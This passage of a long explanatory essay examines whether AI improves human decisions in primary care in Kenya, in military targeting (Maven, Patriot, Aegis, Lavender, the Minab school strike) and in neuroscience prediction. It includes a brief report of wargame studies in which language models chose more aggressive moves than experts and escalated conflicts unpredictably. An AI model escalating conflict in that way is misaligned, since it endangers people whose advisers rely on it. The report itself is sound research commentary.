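| Diagnosis | 16% | 7% to 24% | 18 |
| Treatment | 13% | 7% to 18% | 14 |

These figures imply that diagnostic errors fell from about 35% of visits to 29%, and treatment errors from about 57% to 49%. This is augmentation, but the study can't show synergy because it had no AI-only group. The program works from notes, so it couldn't handle a visit without someone to write them.

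The doctors often disagreed about what counted as an error, and when two of them rated the same visit, their agreement was only modestly better than chance. Random disagreement like this usually makes a real difference harder to detect rather than creating a false one.

A more serious problem is that the raters saw only the clinicians' notes. AI Consult pushes clinicians to write more, and by the end those who had it wrote about 600 characters per visit, compared with 490 for the others. A fuller note can make the same care look better. For instance, raters could fault a diagnosis for being more specific than the notes supported, which a clinician could fix by adding a sentence. Fuller notes probably explain part of the 32% fall in history errors, but they don't easily explain why the raters also found fewer wrong medicines.

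Both organizations behind the study had an interest in a good result. OpenAI made the model, paid for the study, selected the raters and took part in the analysis, while Penda developed the tool and employed many of the authors. Blind rating limits how much these interests could have affected the results, but it can't correct for the effect of longer notes.

The patients reported no clear benefit. In a follow-up call eight days after the visit, 3.8% of those in the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they weren't feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance. Only about 39% of patients answered the call.

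### Alert fatigue

People who see too many unhelpful alerts tend to stop paying attention to them, which is known as alert fatigue. This was a risk with AI Consult because its red alerts were frequent. In 35% to 45% of visits in the AI group, at least one field produced a red alert on its first check. The typical clinician in that group had 395 visits in eleven weeks, and so would have seen a red alert in roughly 140 to 180 of them.

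Penda had to adjust the threshold for red alerts several times. An early version gave too many red alerts for details missing from the patient's history. It was reasonable to ask for these details, but providing them all would have required too large a change in how clinicians worked, so Penda relaxed the rule. It kept red alerts for missing vital signs, such as temperature and heart rate, because clinicians need them to choose tests and make a diagnosis. Testing also revealed a fault: closing one red alert triggered a check of a half-typed note, which produced another red alert.

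Penda tracked the share of visits that ended with a red alert unresolved, to see whether clinicians acted on the alerts. At first the share was 35–40% in both groups, so clinicians who could see the alerts did hardly better than those who couldn't. Penda made the program faster because some alerts were arriving too late to be useful. It also coached clinicians and showed them how their rates compared with their colleagues'. The share fell to 20% in the AI group and stayed at about 40% in the other. The reduction in treatment errors was 4% in the first month (−3% to 11%) and 13% afterwards. The intervals overlap, so this is only weak evidence that the coaching and the faster program improved care.

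Rewarding clinicians for clearing alerts is also risky, because they can clear one by rewording their notes or following bad advice. The raters' judgements show how closely the final colour matched the quality of care.

| Final colour | Visits with a diagnostic error | Visits with a treatment error |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 46% | 68% |
| Yellow | 35% | 54% |
| Green | 21% | 34% |

The colours are informative for treatments, but raters found no error in about a third of those with a red alert and found one in about a third of those with a green tick. For the choice of tests, the error rate was about 30% whatever the colour. Clinicians who assume that green means no error will therefore miss many errors.

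### The randomised trial

Four days after that study ended, a second one began in 16 Penda clinics. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with AI Consult (52) or without it (51). They enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI gave Penda free computing and technical advice but had no part in the trial itself. Two authors hold stock options in Penda.

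The main measure was treatment failure within 14 days. This included coming back with the same symptoms, needing unplanned care at a higher-level facility, and safety problems such as a missed diagnosis or death. Researchers phoned patients on days 3 and 14. A panel of six Kenyan family doctors, who didn't know which group each patient was in, decided which reports counted as failures.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with AI (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). In these raw figures, the odds of failure (failures divided by non-failures) were 8% higher with AI, an odds ratio of 1.08. After adjustment for differences between clinics and between clinical officers, the odds were 23% lower with AI, an odds ratio of 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08).

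This can happen if, for example, AI cuts failures by a fifth in each of two clinics, but most of the patients whose clinicians use AI attend the clinic where failures are common.

| | Failures without AI | Failures with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk clinic | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) |
| High-risk clinic | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) | 96 of 3,000 (3.2%) |
| Both clinics | 70 of 4,000 (1.75%) | 104 of 4,000 (2.6%) |

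AI does better in each clinic but worse overall. Agweyu and colleagues don't explain the reversal in their own figures, but a similar effect is a likely cause. They assigned clinicians rather than patients to the two groups, which ended up unevenly spread across the clinics. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 23% of the patients whose clinicians had AI and 9% of those whose clinicians didn't, while Pipeline supplied 2% and 13%.

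The adjusted figure is the fairer comparison, but it doesn't demonstrate a benefit. The confidence interval runs from 45% lower odds to 8% higher, so it includes the possibility of no effect. WEMU reports "a 23% decrease in treatment failures" that was not statistically significant. The 23% is the drop in adjusted odds, and the actual number of failures was higher with AI.

The trial may also have underestimated the tool's effect. Clinical officers from both groups worked in the same clinics and could share what they had learned. Some of the control group had probably used AI Consult in the earlier study. By the end of that study, clinicians with the tool were triggering fewer red alerts on their first try. If those in the control group kept that improvement, it would have narrowed the gap between the groups.

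### Why rare outcomes need very large trials

Agweyu and colleagues planned the trial to detect a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1%. Few medical tools halve failures, and smaller effects need many more patients. A standard formula gives the approximate total:

patients = 2 × 1.5 × 7.84 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

Here p is the failure rate without AI and q is the rate with it. The 2 accounts for the two groups, and the 1.5 is the trial's own allowance for similar outcomes among patients of the same clinician. The 7.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual significance level. Because the difference is squared, detecting one half as large requires a trial about four times as large.

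| Failure rate without AI | Failure rate with AI | Patients needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0% | 1.0% | 6,900 |
| 2.0% | 1.5% | 32,000 |
| 2.0% | 1.75% | 138,000 |

The trial aimed for 9,000 patients, partly to allow for dropouts. The last row shows what we might expect if treatment failures fell by about 13%, as treatment errors did in the 2025 study. Bilal Mateen, a co-author of the trial, gave WEMU a similar estimate of 139,000 patients for detecting a meaningful difference. Penda has about 400,000 visits a year, so it could find that many patients. It would be harder to get their consent, phone each of them twice and have doctors review the reported failures.

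Deaths and hospital stays matter more than return visits but are even rarer. They affected 14 patients in the AI group and 17 in the group without AI, far too few to tell whether AI made a difference.

### Better decisions without better outcomes

The trial's panel also reviewed notes from 2,000 visits and preferred those written with AI. Those notes had 1.74 times the odds of a better rating for the diagnosis (1.28 to 2.36), 1.71 times for the treatment plan (1.25 to 2.34) and 1.68 times for completeness (1.24 to 2.27).

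The notes clearly improved, but measures of specific decisions showed less improvement, so it is less clear that treatment got better. There was no clear difference in the correct use of antibiotics, incorrect prescribing of malaria drugs, new diagnoses of high blood pressure or diagnosis of malnutrition in children. Some of these groups were small, and the interval for correct antibiotic use (0.48 to 1.55) is consistent with a large effect in either direction. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents per patient, more than the 4 cents it cost to run the model.

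Better treatment may not show up in patient outcomes. In the 2025 study, the raters found treatment errors in about half of visits, yet only about 4% of the patients who answered the call weren't feeling better after eight days. Most people with a cough or a fever recover whether or not their treatment was ideal. Prescribing an unnecessary antibiotic is an error, but the harm may come later or to other people if bacteria become resistant.

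Patients' behavior after a visit can also be a poor guide to the quality of their care. Korom and colleagues found that patients who received an inappropriate medicine were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than those who received only appropriate ones (12.3%), probably because patients who expected a medicine and got one were satisfied. A tool that stops unnecessary prescriptions could therefore improve patients' care while causing more of them to go to other clinics.

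Good advice has no effect if nobody acts on it. In each group of the 2025 study, one patient died after the program had produced several red alerts. One was a young adult with chest pain whose clinician had no access to the alerts. The other was an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen. The infant's clinician was supposed to see the alerts, which recommended giving oxygen. Korom and colleagues can't tell whether the clinician did, because red alerts weren't reliably visible so early in the study. They judge that both deaths might have been preventable.

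### Were clinicians right to ignore red alerts?

The trial's panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts, the most serious warnings, to find out how clinicians handled them. It rated 494 alerts definitely safe and appropriate and 424 mostly so, 92% in total. It considered 42 at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate and was neutral about the other 40. Clinicians followed 19.5% of the alerts fully, 57.3% partly and 23.2% not at all. The panel judged the clinicians' response justified in only 28.4% of cases.

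These totals suggest a good deal of underreliance. Clinicians rejected 232 alerts outright, but only 82 of the 1,000 alerts fell short of "mostly safe and appropriate", so clinicians rejected advice that the panel approved of at least 150 times. Even if the panel objected to all 195 cases in which clinicians fully followed the advice, it must have found at least 521 of the other 805 responses unjustified.

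Still, advice can be safe and appropriate without being worth following. A reminder to record a child's weight is appropriate, but it may not change the treatment. Njeri told WEMU that the recommendations were seldom wrong but helped her only about half the time. "Partly followed" is also hard to interpret, because it covers both a clinician who corrects a dangerous dose but skips a minor suggestion and one who follows the minor suggestion but leaves the dose uncorrected.

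The panel also judged the visits afterwards and did not see the patients. A clinician may have known that a family couldn't pay for a test, that the clinic had run out of a drug or that the patient had already left. Some clinicians may have acted on an alert without recording it. One clinician in the 2025 study complained of getting red alerts for prescribing injections even after noting that the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep medicine down. Broken-leg cases like these probably account for some of the 716 responses that the panel found unjustified, but nobody has measured how many. Asking clinicians for a short reason whenever they override a red alert would help to show how many, but it would add to their work.

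The review covered only red alerts, so it did not measure the errors that GPT-4o missed. A newer model might catch more of them. But the panel already approved of 92% of the red alerts, so better advice alone would probably help little in cases where clinicians saw a good warning and did not change their decision.

### Certified software that saved time

The ALLIANCE trial found the opposite problem. It tested Prof. Valmed, a language-model system that has been legal to sell in the EU as a medical product since March 2025. According to MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026), 82 doctors in Germany and Norway diagnosed three written cases of rheumatic disease. Half the doctors used Prof. Valmed and half used their usual resources. The results are in a preprint and have not been peer reviewed.

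Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors’ diagnostic accuracy* (2026) reports on doctors who first gave a diagnosis unaided and then used either the Prof. Valmed software or their usual resources. Accuracy rose from 22.2% to 33.3% with Prof. Valmed and from 23.3% to 35.0% with the usual resources. Without the comparison group, someone could easily have credited the software with the whole 11-point gain. The software alone was also right 33.3% of the time. Doctors who used it took an average of 94 seconds per case, compared with 206 for the others.

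The researchers saw signs of substantial overreliance in this trial and little underreliance. Doctors using Prof. Valmed were 57% confident on average, although they were right only a third of the time. One difference from Penda is that Prof. Valmed offers a diagnosis to a doctor who is looking for one, while AI Consult criticizes a decision the clinician has already made. It is therefore easier to follow Prof. Valmed's advice than to ignore it, while the opposite is true of AI Consult. The cases also differed. The diseases in ALLIANCE were rare and only about a quarter of the doctors were rheumatologists, so many had little knowledge of their own to check the software's answer against.

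The form of the advice also affects how long the work takes. Prof. Valmed replaced a search that doctors would otherwise have done themselves, while AI Consult added a check to the visit. In the 2025 study, the median time with a clinician was 16.4 minutes with AI Consult and 13.0 minutes without it. In the later trial, the median consultation took 11 minutes in both groups, so the extra time may be avoidable. A hospital could reasonably buy software that only saves time, but three cases are too few to show that Prof. Valmed does so without making doctors less accurate.

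## How do armed forces check AI recommendations, and do they decide better with them?

Military staff can rarely check a proposed target as directly as the clinical officer in Nairobi, who could respond to an alert by listening to the child's heart. They mostly work from images, intercepted messages and reports that other people collected, sometimes years earlier, and the software may have based its recommendation on the same material. Getting new evidence can take more time than they have.

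### From detection to approval

The US military calls the route from finding a target to striking it the "kill chain". Much of it now runs through the Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), Maven merges more than 150 data inputs and is used between the first intelligence and the later reviews. The table shows the steps of a simplified planned strike and what software of this kind can do at each one, not what Maven did in any particular operation.

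| Step | What AI can do | What a person can check |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Mark vehicles, launchers or buildings in satellite and drone images | Whether the object in the image fits the label |
| Identification | Merge images, messages and database entries into one record | How old each entry is, where it came from and whether a new image agrees with it |
| Nomination and ranking | Propose targets and order them by importance | Whether the target serves the commander's aims, and what the list leaves out |
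| Planning | Draft options with weapons, aircraft and timing | Whether the plan would work and who else is nearby |
| Legal and civilian-harm review | Find protected sites and estimate damage | Whether the site is military and the expected harm to civilians is lawful |
| Approval | Summarize the case | Whether the evidence is good enough, and whether to wait |

The software's false alarms are easier to catch than the targets it misses. Someone who looks closely at an image may see that a supposed missile launcher is a bus, but nothing prompts anyone to look for a launcher the software has overlooked. Ranking can also hide targets further down the list. A commentary in War on the Rocks describes this as part of the "triage trap", in which the software determines which options a commander ever sees.

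Later reviews may not correct an early mistake about what a target is. A lawyer who weighs harm to civilians against the value of destroying a naval headquarters can reason well and still reach a terrible answer if the building is now a school. In British doctrine, as War on the Rocks describes it, a policy adviser also asks whether a lawful strike is wise. A strike might be unwise if, for example, the enemy commander in the building is in secret ceasefire talks. The adviser may well know things about those talks that no database contains, but that knowledge doesn't help identify the building.

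### How much checking fits into a day?

As an example with invented figures, suppose that ten reviewers share 1,000 nominations and each work twelve hours. They have 7,200 minutes between them, or 7.2 minutes for each nomination. That is enough to read a summary and look at a few images, but probably not to order a new satellite picture and wait for it.

Suppose also that 30 of the nominations are wrong, and that a thorough check takes 45 minutes and always finds the error. The team can do 160 thorough checks. If it picks the nominations at random, it will find about 5 of the 30 errors. If a program instead picked the 160 with the oldest or most contradictory evidence, and 20 of the errors were among them, the team would find all 20. A second ranking, by how doubtful the evidence is, would therefore help the team choose what to check, which ranking targets by military importance doesn't do.

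War on the Rocks calculates about 86 seconds per targeting decision by dividing a day by the thousand strikes that the US reportedly carried out in the first 24 hours of its 2026 war with Iran. This is the average gap between strikes, not the time anyone spent on one, since many teams can work at once and staff can prepare targets long before a war. To know how carefully people checked, we would need the number of reviewers and the hours they worked.

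A 2024 Bloomberg article by Katrina Manson, *AI Warfare Is Already Here*, comes closer to measuring how fast individuals work. One soldier told her that he could sign off on 80 targets an hour with Maven, or one every 45 seconds, compared with 30 an hour without it. The article also reported that soldiers identified tanks correctly 84% of the time, compared with about 60% for Maven, whose accuracy fell below 30% in snow. On those figures, a soldier who accepted every label would do much worse than one who ignored them all. The software has changed since then, and the two accuracy figures don't measure how well soldiers did with its help.

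### Patriot and Aegis

People have even less time in air defence. The US Army's Patriot, a land-based missile battery, and the US Navy's Aegis, which runs on cruisers and destroyers, have long been able to track aircraft and missiles, classify them and fire with little or no human action.

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March, a battery destroyed a British Tornado, killing both crew members. The system had classified the plane as a missile that homes in on radar, and the Tornado did not return the signal that should have identified it as friendly. On 2 April, the system misclassified an American F/A-18 as a ballistic missile, and a battery shot it down, killing the pilot. Patriot batteries also engaged nine Iraqi missiles, so about two in eleven of their engagements were against friendly aircraft.

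According to the British Ministry of Defence's 2004 summary of its inquiry into the loss of the Tornado, the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and it had covered generic threats rather than false alarms. The inquiry concluded that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the plane as its flight path changed. The crew could therefore have checked the classification by watching for longer, but they believed a missile was heading for them, and if they had been right, waiting could have killed them.

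The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's record in 2005 and criticised its largely automatic way of operating. It also noted that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties over an area with some 60 Patriot units, which could have produced millions of sightings of friendly planes, each a chance for a mistake. At that volume, even an error rate of one in a million is likely to cause deaths.

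On Aegis ships, the captain and crew write rules in advance about which objects the system may engage and how much it may do by itself, and they can change these rules as the threat changes. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, compares Aegis with the Patriot missile system in his book *Army of None* (2018). He credits the Aegis crews' training and their habit of treating the automation as something they direct and must answer for.

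The worst accident involving an Aegis ship happened even though the system's data were correct. On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when it shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. The Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that Aegis had worked as designed. Its recordings showed that the aircraft was climbing and sending a civilian signal, but crew members reported that it was descending and sending a military one. The captain believed that an Iranian F-14 was attacking his ship.

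The display made this mistake easier to make. During a battle, an operator had to read the aircraft's altitude, remember it and compare it with a later reading to tell whether the aircraft was climbing. Fogarty recommended showing altitude on the ship's large screens. The crew had access to correct data but reached the wrong conclusion. They didn't knowingly reject the data, so this isn't quite underreliance. The captain of a nearby frigate, the USS Sides, had concluded that the same aircraft was not a threat.

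Aegis still depended on how well its crew had prepared long after 1988, so its later record doesn't prove that good training solves the problem. On 22 December 2024, the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea and fired at a second one. Both crew members of the first plane ejected and survived. The Navy's investigation, released in December 2025, found that the causes included too little training with the rest of the carrier group and a crew that didn't challenge mistakes firmly enough.

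The comparison between Patriot and Aegis isn't controlled, since ships and land batteries face different threats and air traffic. But the cases show that limiting what the machine may do by itself isn't enough. The Patriot crew needed practice at questioning the system's classifications, and the crew of the Vincennes needed a display and a routine that would make them notice that the data contradicted their fears.

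### Lavender and the Gospel

Air defence software responds to something already in the sky. Israel's war in Gaza raised the question of what happens when software helps to choose people and buildings to attack. In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham published *'Lavender'* in +972 Magazine, based on interviews with six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers. They said the Lavender system rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to belong to an armed group, and marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in the first weeks of the war.

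According to the officers, the army checked a sample of several hundred names by hand, found that about 90% were correct and then approved wide use of the list. Some said they spent about 20 seconds on each person before authorizing a strike, mostly to confirm that the target was a man. If the 10% error rate applied to all 37,000 people on the list, about 3,700 of them did not belong there. At 20 seconds each, ten people working twelve-hour days could check the whole list in less than two days.

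If this account is accurate, the check would reveal a mistake when the software had marked a woman, but not when it had marked a policeman, a relative or a man who shared a militant's name. The officers used a fact from outside the recommendation, but it could not distinguish fighters from most of the people the system was likely to confuse with them.

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejected the description and said they don't use an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. They described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said analysts must independently examine whether each target meets the requirements of international law and the army's own rules. The dispute is about what Lavender produced and how much work an analyst did before a strike. No outside body has published an inspection of the system or its records that could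 settle it.

The Gospel, which recommends buildings and other structures as targets, is less disputed. The IDF have confirmed that it helps them produce targets quickly. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said in 2023 that the army had once produced about 50 targets a year in Gaza and that the machine produced 100 a day. The IDF say the aim is a complete match between the machine's recommendation and a person's identification. A match is reassuring only if analysts identify the target before they see the recommendation.

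Hehir's opinion piece *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* (2026), which calls for binding rules on autonomous weapons, states as fact that operators in Gaza took only seconds to approve strikes. The officers' accounts are serious evidence, and several agree with each other, but they come from one group of anonymous sources and the army disputes them.

### Maven in the war with Iran

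The United States and Israel began their attack on Iran on 28 February 2026. The Los Angeles Times reports that they struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and Hehir writes that they claimed to have struck 4,000 in the first four days. People involved in the Pentagon's internal review said that staff used to need hours to prepare lists of proposed targets and assess how well each one fit the aims of an operation. Before this attack, Maven cut much of that work to several minutes.

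*There is no battlefield exception to human-centered AI* (Gupta, 2026) cites Washington Post reporting that Maven suggested targets, gave their precise coordinates and ranked them by importance. Maven ran partly on Anthropic's Claude, but neither Gupta nor War on the Rocks names the version, and it is unclear which of these tasks Claude did. A language model that summarizes reports can make different mistakes from a program that finds launchers in images, so we can infer little about what staff should have checked if we know only that "AI" took part.

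### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. There is no final death count, but the Los Angeles Times reports more than 150 deaths, including at least 123 children, and Iranian state media reported 168. The US government has not publicly accepted responsibility, but officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation say that some Pentagon personnel knew within hours that the missiles were American. A UN fact-finding mission also found reasonable grounds to believe that US forces carried out the strike.

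The best-established facts are that the building was a school and that anyone could have found this out. It stood on land that had once been part of a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Commercial satellite images show that walls separated it from the base by about 2017, and an image from 2018 shows a football pitch and play markings. Military Times reports that the school had its own website and was active on social media.

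According to the officials, the US military's records still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. An American analyst had noticed changes there in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. The people approving targets were therefore unlikely to see this information, which could have prevented the strike.

Old images may also have played a part. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* cites a New York Times finding that targeting staff relied on satellite images about seven years old that did not show the school. But judging by the commercial images, a picture from early 2019 should have shown the walls and the painted playground. The military's images may have been older than reported or less detailed, or nobody may have recognized what they showed. New images would have helped in the first two cases but not necessarily in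 the third.

#### Did Maven choose the school?

By April 2026, nobody had established that it did. Gupta reports that a former senior defence official warned the Post against assuming it did, because the site had probably been on American target lists for years. A preliminary review pointed to an intelligence error about the location.

The officials who spoke to Bloomberg for the September article said that the military fed the site, still with its old classification, into Maven along with other potential targets, and that the site "ultimately emerged as one of the recommended Day 1 targets." On this account, people or older systems, not Maven, had mistaken the school for a base years before. The officials' wording doesn't make clear whether Maven's ranking moved the site onto the first-day list or staff put it there with Maven's help.

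They also said that some staff at US Central Command, which carried out the attack, relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent information. Nobody has explained why the staff expected this. Palantir replied that it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

Maven may have done what its contract required while staff believed that it did more. If so, no part of the software failed, yet the site was approved without anyone checking the age of its record. Staff may have taken the absence of a warning as a sign that the record was sound, as a radiologist may when a background program raises no alert. This differs from ordinary overreliance, and a more accurate ranking would not have helped staff who were mistaken about what the software checked.

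Palantir has since added a function that rechecks the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that it has already caught some anomalies. Outsiders can't judge how useful it is without knowing how many errors it misses and how many false alarms it raises. It also needs access to the right records. A program that searched only the main database would not have found the analyst's note from 2019.

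#### Other missed checks

The officials blamed the strike on a series of smaller failures rather than on AI alone. One was an order for an overwhelming first attack, which left little time to finalize targets. The Pentagon had also cut its staff for preventing civilian harm by about 90%, and Central Command's own team had gone from ten people to one. Nobody from these teams reviewed the Minab site, although such reviews had become routine in recent years. Reviewers map the civilians and civilian buildings around a target, providing the kind of independent evidence that the rest of the process lacked. The officials could not say whether a review would have raised questions about the school.

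#### What have official bodies found?

The UN mission published its conclusions in September 2026. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the mission found the school building was the intended point of impact, which rules out a stray missile meant for the base next door. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was an indiscriminate attack and a war crime. It said the US was aware of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian site and acted recklessly. The report isn't legally binding, and the White House and the State Department rejected it.

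The mission's account of the intelligence differs from that of the Pentagon officials. The mission found that the US relied on information that a senior Iranian commander was at the site and didn't adequately verify it, according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. The officials instead stressed an outdated label on the building. Both could have contributed, but checking a building's label requires a recent image, while checking a report of someone's whereabouts requires a second source.

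The Pentagon began its full investigation in March 2026 and had not released the results by mid-October. *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, in The Straits Times, reports that officials intended to wait until after the elections, while the Pentagon said the investigation was still going on. The claim that staff relied too much on AI therefore rests on unnamed officials familiar with the investigation. They are well placed to know but may have reasons to stress some causes over others, and nobody can yet compare their account with Maven's records.

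### Three experiments

Wars don't provide a comparison group, so studies that have one are useful. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, by the political scientists Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024), tested 9,000 adults, about 1,000 in each of nine countries: the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Participants decided whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then received advice that they were told came from either a human analyst or an AI, and could change their answer.

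Horowitz and Kahn found, as they expected, that people's response to AI advice depended on how much they knew about AI. Those with the least knowledge and experience of it were slightly averse to its advice. People with a little more were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among those who knew the most. Task difficulty, general trust in AI and whether the adviser was described as highly competent also made a difference.

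If the same pattern holds for soldiers, a short introduction to AI could make some of them rely on it too much. But the study compared different people rather than following the same people as they learned, and people who know a lot about AI may differ in other ways. The participants were members of the public with nothing at stake. The experiment measured how people respond to advice labelled as coming from AI, so it can't show whether any real military system improves decisions.

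In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Max Lamparth and colleagues had 214 national security specialists play a wargame in teams, advising the US president during a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The researchers then had versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 language models play the same game in place of the teams.

The models and the experts chose broadly similar responses overall but differed on individual actions, and the models could be more aggressive. The results depended on which model the researchers used and on whether it chose directly or first wrote out a discussion between imaginary players. The imaginary players disagreed much less than one expects of a real team. Telling a model to simulate extreme characters, such as pacifists or aggressive sociopaths, made no significant difference.

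That last finding is a good reason not to use these models to predict how a group of people would act. It is weaker evidence about whether they would make good advisers, because no team of experts received a model's advice. The moves also couldn't be scored as right or wrong, because an aggressive move might prevent a war or start one, and a game can't show which. Gupta mentions another simulation from 2024, in which all five language models tested escalated conflicts in ways that were hard to predict. Newer models may behave differently, but someone would have to test them on the same scenarios to find out.

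The US Air Force's DASH trials (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming) come closest to real military planning. In 2025, software teams and military staff worked on problems such as choosing which aircraft or weapons to send against a set of targets. After the second trial, the Air Force reported that the software produced recommendations in under ten seconds and generated 30 times as many options as people working without it, with an error rate similar to theirs.

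The quality of the plans is harder to judge. In September 2025, Major General Robert Claude, who was involved in the programme, said that software had produced ten plans in about ten seconds, while people took about 16 minutes to produce three. He added that not all of the software's plans were completely viable. But the Air Force later reported that 97% of the plans from the best software were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48% of the plans that people made in about 19 minutes.

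The second comparison compares the best of several programs with ordinary human performance. A fairer one would use the average program or the best human team. It would also help to know who judged the plans and whether the judges knew which came from software. Even so, a gap of 49 percentage points is large enough to suggest that some planning software had become very good at this kind of task.

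### Did any of them measure synergy?

None of the three experiments shows synergy. Horowitz and Kahn tested how people respond to advice, and Lamparth and colleagues tested people and models separately. The DASH figures compare software with unaided people and include no separate score for plans that people had reviewed and corrected. If 97% of the software's plans really are viable, a reviewer has only three bad plans in a hundred to catch and could easily do harm by changing good ones. She would be more useful checking whether the software was given the right problem.

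Speed can be valuable even without synergy. A mobile launcher may drive away within ten minutes, and a ship has less time than that to stop an incoming missile. In such cases, a slower decision may be no better than a wrong one. AI can also reduce the number of staff needed. Emelia Probasco's *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), a study of how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven, reports that about 20 people could do targeting work comparable to that of more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If software prepares a target list in minutes rather than hours, staff could use the time saved to check it more thoroughly by looking for new evidence. Before the attack on Iran, the time saved seems to have gone into striking more targets sooner instead.

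War on the Rocks also suggests having AI argue against each proposed target on legal, ethical and strategic grounds. How much this helps would depend on which records the AI can search, as with Palantir's new function.

Measuring the quality of real decisions is harder than measuring their speed. After a strike, someone has to find out what was at the site, and if staff reject a target, they may never learn whether they were right. Records are also incomplete. Hehir writes that when people asked about civilian deaths in Iraq in 2024, the Pentagon said it couldn't determine whether the strikes had involved AI. At a congressional hearing in September 2026, according to Military Times, the researcher Steve Feldstein asked how far, if at all, the Pentagon is verifying the accuracy of its thousands of strikes.

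An armed force could avoid some of these problems by testing its staff on old cases whose answers it now knows. The cases could include both real military sites and buildings that had changed use. Staff alone, the software alone and staff with the software could each judge the same cases within the same time limit. The force would have to count decisions to strike civilian sites separately from failures to identify military ones.

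## Do scientists judge research better with AI, and how do they check its results?

Scientists usually have more time than a targeting officer, and they can often run a new test. How much that helps depends on what they are checking. A reviewer who uses AI to assess a colleague's paper can read the paper and form her own opinion, but a mathematician who receives a proof from an AI has to decide whether to believe something that nobody has worked out before.

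### Predicting the results of experiments

Someone who knows a field well should often be able to predict how an experiment will turn out. BrainBench, a test from *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024), measures this ability. Neuroscientists wrote altered versions of 200 abstracts that the *Journal of Neuroscience* published in 2023, giving each a different but plausible result. Then 171 other neuroscientists and 15 language models, including versions of Llama 2 and Mistral, tried to tell the originals from the altered versions.

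The models didn't answer a question. A language model gives each word a probability based on the words before it, and perplexity measures how badly it predicted a whole passage:

perplexity = exp(−average log probability of the words)

Luo and colleagues counted the version with the lower perplexity as the model's choice, and the size of the difference as its confidence.

The models averaged 81.4% and the neuroscientists 63.4%, compared with 50% for guessing. Counting only answers from the people with the most self-reported expertise on each case raised the human score to 66.2%. The models probably hadn't memorized the papers, since they did no better on those from early 2023 than on later ones, though the earlier papers were more likely to have been online before the models were trained. The models did much worse when given only the sentences with the results, so they were also using the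 background and methods.

Doing well on BrainBench doesn't mean that the language models understood the experiments as a neuroscientist would. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) reports that models trained on text in reverse order also did very well on the test, and concludes that language models are general pattern learners. Such patterns can produce good forecasts, but they don't give a scientist a reason she can examine. BrainBench also covers only published results and offers only two outcomes for each. A scientist planning an experiment has to consider many outcomes, including failures that journals rarely publish.

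### How a weaker judge can still add accuracy

Different cases were hard for the neuroscientists and the models. On a scale where 1 means the same order of difficulty and 0 means no relation, the correlation between a model and the neuroscientists was 0.15, compared with 0.75 between two models. The neuroscientists and the models were also right more often when they were more confident. Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, used these two facts to combine human and model answers. They used 503 human judgements on 100 cases that GPT-4 had written, and answers from three sizes of Llama 2 chat model from 2023. A program combined the answers, so no neuroscientist saw a model's answer.

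For each case, the program works in four steps:

1. It turns each judgement into a number, positive for abstract A and negative for abstract B. The size of the number is the judge's confidence.
2. It multiplies each number by a weight for that judge. The program learns the weights from other cases with known answers, and a judge whose confident answers were usually right gets a larger one.
3. It adds up the results and converts the total into a probability that A is real.
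4. It chooses A if the probability is above 50%, and B otherwise.

With one human and one machine, the third step is

probability of A = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(b + w<sub>H</sub>x<sub>H</sub> + w<sub>M</sub>x<sub>M</sub>)</sup>)

Here x<sub>H</sub> and x<sub>M</sub> are the signed confidences of the human and the machine, w<sub>H</sub> and w<sub>M</sub> are their weights, and b corrects for any general tilt towards A or B.

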